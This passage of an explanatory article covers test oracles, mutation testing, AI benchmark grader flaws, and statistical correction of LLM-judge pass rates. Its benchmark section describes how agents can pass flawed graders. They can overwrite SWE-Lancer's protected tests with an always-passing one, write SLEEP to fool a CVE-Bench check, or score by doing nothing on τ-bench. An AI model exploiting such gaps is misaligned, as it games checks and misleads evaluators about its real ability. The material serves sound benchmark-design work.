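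Another objection was that joint failures defeat a vote only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that if most versions fail, the system fails to deliver a right result whether or not the wrong outputs are similar. That answer is reasonable for a flight controller, which has to keep working, but less convincing for differential testing, where two different wrong answers would alert the tester.

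Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result came from one small program and did not claim that extra versions are useless. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, far less often than single versions.

### Second implementations by AI models

AI models now make extra implementations easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment from the original specification with coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running code). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-input screening. In a million inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

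Of the 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both versions failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Geometry errors were again the main cause. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. A few other failures came from ambiguity in how the specification treats angles, so those versions may only implement a different interpretation from the reference program's.

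Majority votes among three versions of a program reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very bad version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, and two other versions can easily outvote it. The drop in the mean therefore overstates how much voting would help among versions of similar quality.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks, testing twelve models on 224 contest-style programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the share of cases in which the result passed every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. A tester who takes expected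 answers from an AI-written program should therefore at least use a different model from the one that wrote the code under test. Language models that judge answers can also share errors.

### People

People who check outputs can use knowledge that nobody has written down. Someone reading a payslip may notice that a part-time cleaner earned a million dollars, even if no test sets an upper limit. But checking by hand is slow, and Barr and colleagues describe research on reducing the work, for example by removing redundant tests or generating realistic inputs, which make the results easier to judge.

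People also miss wrong results that look plausible, such as a total that is off by a few cents. A person who works out expected answers in advance may make the same mistake as the programmer. Knight and Leveson argue in their reply that if programmers are likely to make an error, the people who construct the test data are too. A tester who forgets that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees won't write a test for that case. In a study of eight program versions, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

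Asking more people helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. They may also disagree about the right answer, as happens with current AI benchmarks.

### One program and two oracles

How many faults a set of inputs exposes also depends on how much the oracle compares. Staats and colleagues show this with a program that should repeat its input one step later. It has two variables, *out* and *temp*, which both start at 0. At each step it copies *temp* to *out* and then stores the new input in *temp*. The program has one fault, which is that it doubles the input before storing it. With the inputs 7 and 3, it does the following:

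| Step | Input | *out* | Correct *out* | *temp* | Correct *temp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose one oracle compares only *out*, while another compares both variables. After one step *out* is always 0, which is correct, so the oracle that compares only *out* passes every one-step test. The oracle that also compares *temp* detects the fault on any input except 0. Staats and colleagues allow 100 possible inputs, the whole numbers from −49 to 50, and calculate the chance of detecting the fault:

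| Tests | Compare only *out* | Compare *out* and *temp* |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

A single two-step test is better than all 100 one-step tests with the weaker oracle, but worse with the stronger oracle. Which tests are better therefore depends on what the oracle compares.

Whether comparing *temp* helps also depends on the program. Suppose the program stored the input correctly and doubled it only when copying it to *out*. Its outputs would be the same as before, but *temp* would always be correct, so all 100 one-step tests would miss the fault with either oracle.

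Staats and colleagues call one oracle at least as powerful as another on a set of tests if it detects every failure that the other detects. An oracle that compares more variables is at least as powerful, as long as it never rejects correct behaviour. That condition can fail if the oracle compares internal values. A program that stores double the input in *temp* and halves it when copying it to *out* would produce the right outputs, but the oracle that compares *temp* would reject it. Comparing *temp* is appropriate only if people care what the program stores as well as what it returns.

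Researchers often omit the oracle when they report how well a set of tests works. Staats and colleagues mention two influential studies of whether developers can shrink a test suite without losing its ability to find faults. The studies reached conflicting conclusions, and readers cannot easily tell why because the studies left details such as the oracle unstated or implicit.

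## How can you measure what a test suite distinguishes?

Staats and colleagues could calculate how often each oracle would catch the doubled input because they had planted the fault themselves. A tester can apply the same idea to any checker by giving it work with a known fault and seeing whether it returns fail. If it returns pass, the tester has found a distinction the checker doesn't make.

### Two cheap controls

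For almost any task, a tester can try the checker on two controls. The checker should pass the reference solution, which people have already accepted as correct, and fail a submission that does nothing, such as an empty answer, an unchanged program or an agent that takes no action. Both controls are necessary because a checker that accepts everything or rejects everything still gets one of them right.

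These controls take little effort, but several well-known AI benchmarks would have failed them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks for agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One of them, τ-bench, tests how well an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. But the grader counted such a task as a success if the agent left the airline's records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed all of these tasks and scored 38% on the airline section, while an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

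People read the score as a measure of how well an agent handles such requests. An agent that never looked at the ticket hasn't shown that it can handle them, even though it reached the right outcome by leaving the ticket alone.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a similar problem. Some of its tasks have no answer, and the language model that judged the replies accepted an empty reply.

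OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, had the opposite problem. In its Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the live websites they relied on had changed, and the grader looked for parts of a page that had moved or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues found that the broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. They recommend that benchmark developers supply an automatic solver that completes each task correctly. If the developers also reran the solver from time to time, it would start to fail when a website changed.

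A tester can add other crude controls, such as an agent that prints the entire database. In a few τ-bench tasks, the grader only checked whether the reply contained certain text from the database, so this agent passes even though an empty reply fails.

Suspiciously good results are also worth investigating. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, and one of its attacks requires making the website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at this in trial runs. The agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the website. Another check looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log. It was meant to detect an attack in which the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. An agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even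 if the database never executed the command. This flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

However, a checker can pass both basic controls and still be very weak. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Without the password, an agent could still overwrite the files with a test that always passes and score 100%. Running an honest reference solution and an empty one would not have revealed this.

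KernelBench tests programs written for graphics processors by comparing their results with those of a reference program on random inputs. Only the numbers in the inputs varied, while the arrays kept the same shape and memory layout. Programs that would fail on other shapes or layouts could therefore pass, and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. To find a gap like this, a tester needs incorrect programs that give the right result on most inputs.

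### What coverage leaves out

Many developers instead judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage, because tests can't detect a fault in code they never run.

Suppose a shop has a function that multiplies price by quantity and takes 10% off if the quantity is at least ten. A developer writes two tests with a price of $5. The first checks that two units cost $10, and the second checks that twenty units cost less than $100. The first test skips the discount and the second applies it, so together they execute every line and both branches, which is complete coverage.

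But the tests would also accept a function that takes 20% off, or one that starts the discount at eleven units. Coverage shows only that a test reaches the code, not that a fault there would corrupt the state, spread to the output and make an assertion fail. With a 20% discount, the second test produces a wrong total of $80, but the assertion accepts anything below $100. With a discount that starts at eleven units, both tests run the faulty comparison, but it gives the right answer for 2 and for 20, so the fault never corrupts the state.

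Real faults often escape for these reasons. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers of five open-source Java programs had found and fixed. Each fault had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. From these faults they built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed by one test, which the developers had added or strengthened and which exposed the fault. In 258 pairs, the suite that exposed the fault had no higher statement coverage than the other, so coverage alone would have given a developer no reason to add or strengthen the test.

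### Mutation testing

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described a more demanding measure in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a program that passes all its tests.
2. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as + in place of × or > in place of ≥. These copies are called mutants.
3. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, it survives.
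4. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that the tests could in principle kill.
5. The developer looks at the survivors and decides whether each one reveals a missing test.

Real faults are often more complicated than a swapped operator, so the method relies on two hypotheses. The *competent programmer hypothesis* says that programmers write programs that are close to correct. The *coupling effect* says that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones, because complicated faults tend to disturb the program in some of the same ways. Neither is guaranteed to hold for every program. For example, a good programmer who has misread a requirement can write a program far from what the users wanted.

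The table shows four mutants of the discount function and the totals, in dollars, that they return at a price of $5.

| Version | 2 units | 20 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90 | 45 |
| × becomes + | 7 | 22.50 | 13.50 |
| 0.9 becomes 0.8 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| "at least ten" becomes "more than ten" | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Ten becomes eleven | 10 | 90 | 50 |

The developer's two tests kill only the first mutant, which charges $7 for two units. The other three charge $10 for two units and less than $100 for twenty, so the score is 1/4 despite complete coverage. If the developer requires exactly $90 for twenty units, the tests also kill the mutant with the larger discount, and the score rises to 2/4. A third test, which checks that ten units cost $45, kills the remaining two and raises the score to 4/4.

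The last two mutants are the same function if customers can buy only whole units, because "more than ten" then means "at least eleven". Counting them once would change the scores to 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3. A mutation score therefore depends partly on how many near-duplicates the tool produces.

A full score also doesn't mean that every assertion is strict. Suppose the developer had added the test with ten units but left the loose one unchanged. The score would still be 4/4, because the new test also kills the mutant with the larger discount, which charges $40 instead of $45. But none of the four mutants resembles a function that correctly takes 10% off orders of ten to nineteen units and wrongly takes 20% off larger orders, and that function would pass all three tests.

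### Equivalent mutants and wrong intentions

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, changing "at least ten" to "more than nine" makes no difference for whole quantities. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, so it shouldn't count against the tests. But no procedure can recognise all equivalent mutants, for the same reason that no procedure can decide whether any two programs compute the same function. Someone has to check the survivors by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

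Researchers who study large programs often avoid this work by assuming that a mutant is equivalent if the program's entire test suite fails to kill it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) did this for five Java programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, and classified 35% of one program's mutants and 0.4% of another's as equivalent. They acknowledge that the method overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. The full suite also gets a perfect score by definition, so the method is useful for comparing parts of a suite but not for judging the whole.

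A more basic limitation is that mutation testing compares mutants with the program, not with what the program was meant to do. Suppose the shop meant to discount only the tenth unit and any after it. Twenty units at $5 should then cost $94.50 (nine at $5 and eleven at $4.50), but the program charges $90. If the developer wrote the tests with the same misunderstanding, they require $90, so a correct function would fail them, and the mutation score is still 4/4.

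Mutation operators also change only code that exists. If the shop wanted to cap the discount at $50 and the developer forgot, the program has no cap for the tool to change. A developer who looks at the surviving mutants might still think of the missing rule, but the score wouldn't show that it was missing.

### Do the numbers predict how many faults a suite finds?

If mutants were a representative sample of the mistakes people make, the share that survives a test suite would estimate its false-pass rate. Researchers have tested whether mutants are close enough to real mistakes to be useful, and their results conflict. The main difficulty is that larger test suites tend to have higher coverage, kill more mutants and find more faults, so all three could rise together just because there are more tests.

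Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests for the five Java programs. They drew 1,000 subsets of each size for every program that had enough tests, which gave them 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then used Kendall's τ to calculate how closely the rankings by coverage and by mutants killed agreed. τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

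Across test suites of all sizes, the correlation (τ) between statement coverage and mutants killed ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Among suites of the same size, it was always lower, but the size of the drop varied widely. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and to essentially zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times.

They also found that stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative. One was modified condition coverage, which requires tests for every combination of the conditions in a decision. It resembles the coverage that a US aviation standard requires for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find code that needs more tests but is a poor target. However, they measured effectiveness with mutants instead of real faults, and few of their suites reached very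 high coverage.

Just and colleagues tested whether killing mutants is related to finding real faults, using their 357 faults and 230,000 mutants. They called a fault coupled to mutants if the test that exposed it also killed mutants that the earlier suite had missed. By this definition, 73% of the faults were coupled. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators to be coupled. The remaining 17%, about 60 faults, were not coupled to mutants at all, which they regard as an inherent limitation of the method.

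The study also used about 35,000 automatically generated test suites. Suites that killed more mutants were more likely to detect the real fault, even after accounting for coverage, and mutation score predicted detection better than statement coverage did.

But Just and colleagues did not control for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 real faults from the same five Java programs and 70 from four C programs. For each fault they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites from the pool. Mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection when suite size varied, but only weakly among suites of the same size.

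Two findings from the study complicate this result. First, the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size, so trying to kill mutants did help. Second, fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults under study, and the rest add noise to the score. A suite can raise its score a lot by killing mutants unrelated to a given fault, or detect the fault by killing a handful of relevant ones.

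### Why holding size fixed can mislead

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that the weak correlations are largely a product of the method. Reid Holmes, a co-author, had used a similar method in the 2014 study of coverage.

Their statistical objection is that a suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, and if nearly all suites detect it, there is almost nothing left for the mutation score to predict. They illustrate this with a fault in Closure, a compiler for JavaScript. The pool contains 6,068 tests, and 23 of them detect the fault. A random suite with 10% of the pool misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so it detects the fault 91% of the time. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

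| Size of suite, as a share of the pool | Chance of detecting the fault | Observed correlation with mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.12 |

At the largest size in the table, only about 60 of 10,000 random suites miss the fault. The correlation is low because the suites hardly differ in whether they detect the fault, so a low correlation here doesn't show that mutants are irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues varied suite size randomly between 0 and 20% of the pool, the correlation for this fault was 0.70.

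The usual labels for correlations are also misleading here, because they are based on a maximum of 1. If the scores are normally distributed and half the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation with a yes-or-no outcome is about 0.8. If 90% detect it, the maximum is 0.58, so even a perfect predictor could be labelled "moderate".

Chen and colleagues also object that random suites of a fixed size are unrealistic. Developers write tests to check a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that rather than from a target such as 300. They argue that it is better to compare different ways of choosing tests.

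They ran that comparison on the 231 Java faults by picking randomly from the developers' tests, one at a time. In one procedure they kept a test if it increased coverage, in another they kept it if it killed a new mutant, and in a third they kept every test. They repeated this 100 times for each fault. For suites of the same size, choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until coverage was complete, and both worked better than choosing at random. The most effective strategy at every step was to complete coverage first and then target the surviving mutants. They note that Google's approach to mutation testing is similar, although Google chose it for practical reasons.

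When existing test suites were cut down, most that kept their mutation score also kept their ability to detect the fault, while suites that kept only their coverage lost much of that ability.

The dispute is mostly about how to interpret a correlation. Papadakis et al. and Chen et al. agree that tests chosen to kill mutants find more real faults than random tests do, so when a mutant survives, it is useful to ask whether the tests should have caught it. The score is harder to interpret. A score of 80% doesn't mean that the tests catch 80% of real faults, since most mutants don't resemble any real fault and there are real faults that no mutant resembles. The real faults in these studies are also ones that developers found and could reproduce with a test, so the results may not apply to faults that nobody has found.

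### Variants of a reference fix

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding agents that contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of an issue and edits the project's code. The grader then runs tests that the project's developers submitted with their own fix, which serves as the reference solution.

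*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a tool that changes the reference fix and keeps the variants that still pass the tests. It generates some variants with 32 fixed mutation operators, trying each up to ten times per task. For the others, it gives a language model, GPT-5-mini, the issue, the fix and the tests, and requests ten versions per task that a developer might plausibly have written but that are slightly wrong and likely to pass. PROBE then tries to discard equivalent variants, partly by comparing code structure and partly by asking the language model.

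| | Fixed operators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a surviving variant | 50 | 380 |
| Surviving variants | 209 | 1,915 |

Together, the two methods found surviving variants for 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. The language model could change several things at once, such as a condition and the value returned when it holds. In both groups, more than half of the surviving variants changed conditional logic, as the mutants of the shop's discount threshold did.

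The 77% figure needs some care. The language model saw the tests and had instructions to get past them, so the figure says how many tasks have a gap that a determined search can find. It doesn't say how often an honest attempt at the task would fall into one. (Wrong patches that agents really submitted are a separate question.)

Some of the surviving variants may also be equivalent to the reference fix. These would inflate this figure, because each one counts as a gap that doesn't exist, although Li and colleagues suggest that leftover equivalent variants would make their analysis more conservative. The next stage of PROBE provides stronger evidence by writing tests that accept the reference fix and reject a surviving variant. After filtering out tests that depended on implementation details, it had such tests for 211 tasks (42%). For those tasks, running the code shows that the variant behaves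 differently from the reference. For the other 174, the evidence is that the filters classified the variants as not equivalent.

To see why variants survived, Li and colleagues examined a random sample of 77 tasks:

- In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. One fix had to pass several encryption settings on to another program, but the test tried only one configuration.
- In 15, the tests skipped part of the code that the fix had changed, such as the default behaviour.
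- In 13, the assertions were too weak. One fix was supposed to return page objects instead of plain lists, but the test converted the result to a list before checking it, so it couldn't tell the two apart.
- In 6, the tests ran in an unrealistically clean environment, for example one where no database password had been set beforehand.

The clearest case is django-11276, a task from the website framework Django. The issue asked for a change to *escape*, a function that replaces special characters with codes so that a browser displays them correctly. Another function, *urlize*, has to reverse those codes before it turns web addresses into links, so it must be able to read any new format that *escape* uses. The developers therefore changed both functions, but their test checked only the output of *escape*.

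PROBE altered the part of the fix in *urlize*, and the variant passed every test. This showed that the tests did not check whether the two functions still worked together. The agent Trae had submitted a patch that changed *escape* but not *urlize*, and the benchmark had accepted it. The developers' fix passes a test that runs a web address through both functions and checks the resulting link, but Trae's patch fails it.

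Coverage would also have shown this gap, since the test never ran *urlize*. It would have missed the gap involving the page objects, because that test ran the relevant code but didn't check the type of the result.

PROBE treats the reference fix as correct, so it has the same limitation as the discount example. If the developers misunderstood the issue, a variant that solves it properly would count as wrong. Companies that use mutants on their own software can reduce this problem by asking people what could go wrong. Li and colleagues mention ACH, a system at Meta that combines mutation with tests from a language model to protect production code against future faults. Engineers specify the kinds of fault ACH should look for. An engineer might know that a field must never appear in a log, even though nothing in the code says so. If the engineer mentions this, mutants based on it can test for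 a requirement that mutants of the code alone would miss.

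## How likely is it that something that passed is correct?

Mutants and other deliberately wrong submissions help estimate a checker's false-pass rate, the share of wrong work it accepts. Someone whose program has just passed usually wants to know how likely the program is to be correct, which also depends on how much of the submitted work is correct.

Suppose people submit 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct, and the checker passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Then 285 correct programs pass, along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones. About 80% of the 355 programs that pass are therefore correct.

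Now suppose the task is much harder and only 20 of the 1,000 programs are correct. The same checker passes 19 of them, along with 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 117 programs that pass are correct, or about 16%.

In general, let *c* be the share of submitted work that is correct, *a* the chance that correct work passes, and *f* the false-pass rate. Then

share of passes that are right = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

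### How much a pass adds

This formula, a case of Bayes' rule, is simpler in terms of odds. If 300 programs are correct and 700 are wrong, the odds of being correct are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A pass multiplies the odds by *a*/*f*, the *likelihood ratio*:

odds after a pass = odds before × *a*/*f*.

For this checker the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. On the easier task, a pass raises the odds of being correct from 0.43 to about 4.1, a probability of 80%. On the harder task, it raises them from about 0.02 to 0.19, a probability of 16%. The pass is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the odds start much lower on the harder task.

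The ratio also helps decide which of the checker's errors to fix first. The table compares the original checker with one that never rejects correct work and one that passes half as much wrong work.

| Checker | Likelihood ratio | Right passes if 30% is correct | Right passes if 2% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 95%, *f* = 10% | 9.5 | 80% | 16% |
| *a* = 100%, *f* = 10% | 10 | 81% | 17% |
| *a* = 95%, *f* = 5% | 19 | 89% | 28% |

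Removing false rejections barely raises the ratio because *a* is already close to 1, while halving *f* doubles it. If the checker passed only 30% of correct work, raising *a* to 100% would more than triple the ratio. The table doesn't count the correct work lost to false rejections.

The comparison between the two tasks assumes that *f* stays the same. But *f* is an average over the wrong work that people submit. It will be low if most wrong programs crash immediately, and much higher for the same checker if they fail only on rare inputs.

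### Correcting a pass rate

People often report the share of work that passes as if it were the share that is correct. On the easier task that would give 35.5% instead of 30%. The pass rate *q* includes both correct and wrong work:

*q* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f* = *f* + *c*(*a* − *f*).

The difference *a* − *f* is *J*, or Youden's index, which also equals one minus the false-pass rate minus the false-rejection rate. Here *J* is 0.85. If none of the work were correct, 10% would still pass, and each additional percentage point of correct work raises the pass rate by only 0.85 points. Solving for *c* gives

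*c* = (*q* − *f*)/*J*.

Applying the correction to the observed pass rate gives (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.30, the true share of correct work. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when little of the work is correct and too low when most of it is. With the checker above, wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when two-thirds of the work is correct. If 90% were correct, only 86.5% would pass.

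The correction divides by *J*, so it magnifies any error in the pass rate or in *f*. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points if *J* is 0.85 and by 10 points if *J* is 0.1. At *J* = 0 the checker passes correct and wrong work equally often, so the pass rate carries no information about *c*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checkers used in training, cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its *J* was about 0.50.

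### When the error rates are themselves estimates

In practice nobody knows *a* and *f* exactly. Evaluators estimate them by having people label some of the work and comparing the labels with the checker's verdicts. An interval for *c* therefore has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the pass rate. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected estimate:

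[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *c*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *c*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Here *n* is the number of pieces that only the checker graded, *m*₀ is the number of labelled pieces that are wrong, and *m*₁ is the number that are correct. Suppose the checker grades 1,000 programs and people label another 200, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are correct. With the error rates above, the 95% interval is 30% plus or minus about 6 points. Treating *a* and *f* as known would give plus or minus 3.5 points, which is too narrow.

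With the same number of labels, a judge that passes 65% of correct work and 45% of wrong work (*J* = 0.2) would give an interval of about plus or minus 40 points. Grading more programs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

Dividing the labels well between wrong and correct programs reduces the uncertainty, whose largest source in the first example is *f*. For small error rates, Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this division, which gives about 2.6 wrong programs for every correct one in that example.

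An evaluator could also skip the checker and have people label 200 randomly chosen programs. The interval for the share that are correct would be about plus or minus 6.4 points, almost the same as with the checker and the correction. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can beat direct counting only if *J* is at least about 0.71, even with unlimited machine-graded work. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct counting. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark that compares answers.

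The correction can give impossible results when there are few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of a judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such values to zero and computes intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing both the data and the judge's error rates each time. This gives a reasonable interval but doesn't supply missing information. For example, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. The correction can't recover any of them because it starts from the judge's reported rate of zero.

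### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't divide by *J*. It calculates the checker's pass rate on the labelled sample minus the share that humans labelled correct, then subtracts that difference from the raw pass rate. With the checker above and a representative sample, it would subtract about 5.5 points from 35.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction if the labelled work comes from the same population as the rest.

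The share of correct programs in a labelled set often differs from the share in the new work, because people collect labelled sets in advance or deliberately include many mistakes. Suppose half of the labelled programs are correct, compared with 30% of the new ones. The checker would pass 52.5% of the labelled set, so prediction-powered inference would subtract only 2.5 points and give 33%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 30%, because it uses only *a* and *f* from the labelled set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a different correction and reports much narrower intervals for it, but also includes results that show this advantage of Rogan–Gladen. When the labelled set had a different share of correct work from the new set, the proposed correction's estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while the average error of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points.

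But the Rogan–Gladen correction fails if *a* or *f* changes, for example because one model's mistakes are harder for the judge to detect than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

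| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −13 points | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 points | −64 to +53 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | +15 points | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction made the error worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Estimating the error rates separately avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

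Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. If *J* is low or the difference is large, evaluators should weaken the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator. But a high *J* and a small difference don't guarantee an accurate result. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

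A comparison may also become inconclusive once the interval includes all the uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11 percentage points to 3. With only 48 labelled examples per condition, the interval included zero, and the paper does not use the corrected figure as a headline result.

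### What an audit of passes measures

Another way to estimate how many passes are correct is to inspect a random sample of them. If a reviewer inspects 50 passes and finds 4 wrong, the estimated share of wrong passes is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. This estimate doesn't need to be corrected for the checker's error rates, provided the reviewer judges correctly.

The 8% is the share of passes that are wrong. You can't calculate the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong submissions that pass, from this audit because the reviewer hasn't looked at any rejected submissions. Suppose the checker passed 355 of 1,000 submissions and all 645 it rejected were wrong. If 8% of the passes are wrong, about 28 wrong submissions passed and 645 failed, so the false-pass rate is about 4%. If there had been only 400 submissions, with the same 355 passes and 45 rejections, all wrong, the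 false-pass rate would be about 28 out of 73, or 38%.

Both quantities are called the "false positive rate", which causes a lot of confusion. Gupta and Joshi define it as the chance that wrong work passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, evidently use it for the share of passes that are wrong, since they treat it as the limit on the accuracy of accepted work. The checker described at the start passes 10% of wrong work on both tasks, but 20% of its passes are wrong on the easier task and 84% on the harder one.

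The error rate found in an audit applies only to passes from a similar mix of work. If a reviewer finds that 8% of a strong model's passes are wrong, a weaker model's passes on the same tests will probably be wrong more often.

### Trying again until something passes

AI developers often use *resampling*, which means letting a model attempt a task repeatedly and keeping the first attempt that passes. With a perfect checker this can only help, but if the checker is imperfect, each extra attempt also gives wrong work another chance to pass.

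Suppose a model attempts two equally large groups of tasks, and the checker is the same as before. The model's attempts are correct 50% of the time on the easy tasks and 2% of the time on the hard ones. On the easy tasks, 52.5% of attempts pass, and about 90% of those passes are correct. On the hard tasks, 11.7% of attempts pass, and about 16% of those passes are correct.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a pass | Passes that are right | All tasks: right answer accepted | All tasks: wrong answer accepted |
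|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 77% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
| 5 | 72% | 67% | 48% | 24% |
| 20 | 96% | 55% | 53% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 53% | 53% | 47% |

The share of accepted answers that are right falls as the model gets more attempts. For any single task, the chance that an accepted answer is right doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it. But the model soon gets a pass on almost every easy task, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. When the model gets 20 attempts instead of 5, right answers are accepted on another 5% of tasks and wrong answers on another 19%.

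Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit in this example is three attempts, even if attempts take no time or money. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, more attempts always help.

Stroebl and colleagues described this limit early on and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They checked solutions with the original tests, then used much larger test suites to decide which of the passing solutions were correct. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. GPT-4o's first attempt was correct more often than some models' passing solutions, so those models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt however many times they tried.

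The best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers carried a penalty. When that penalty was four times the reward for a right answer, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

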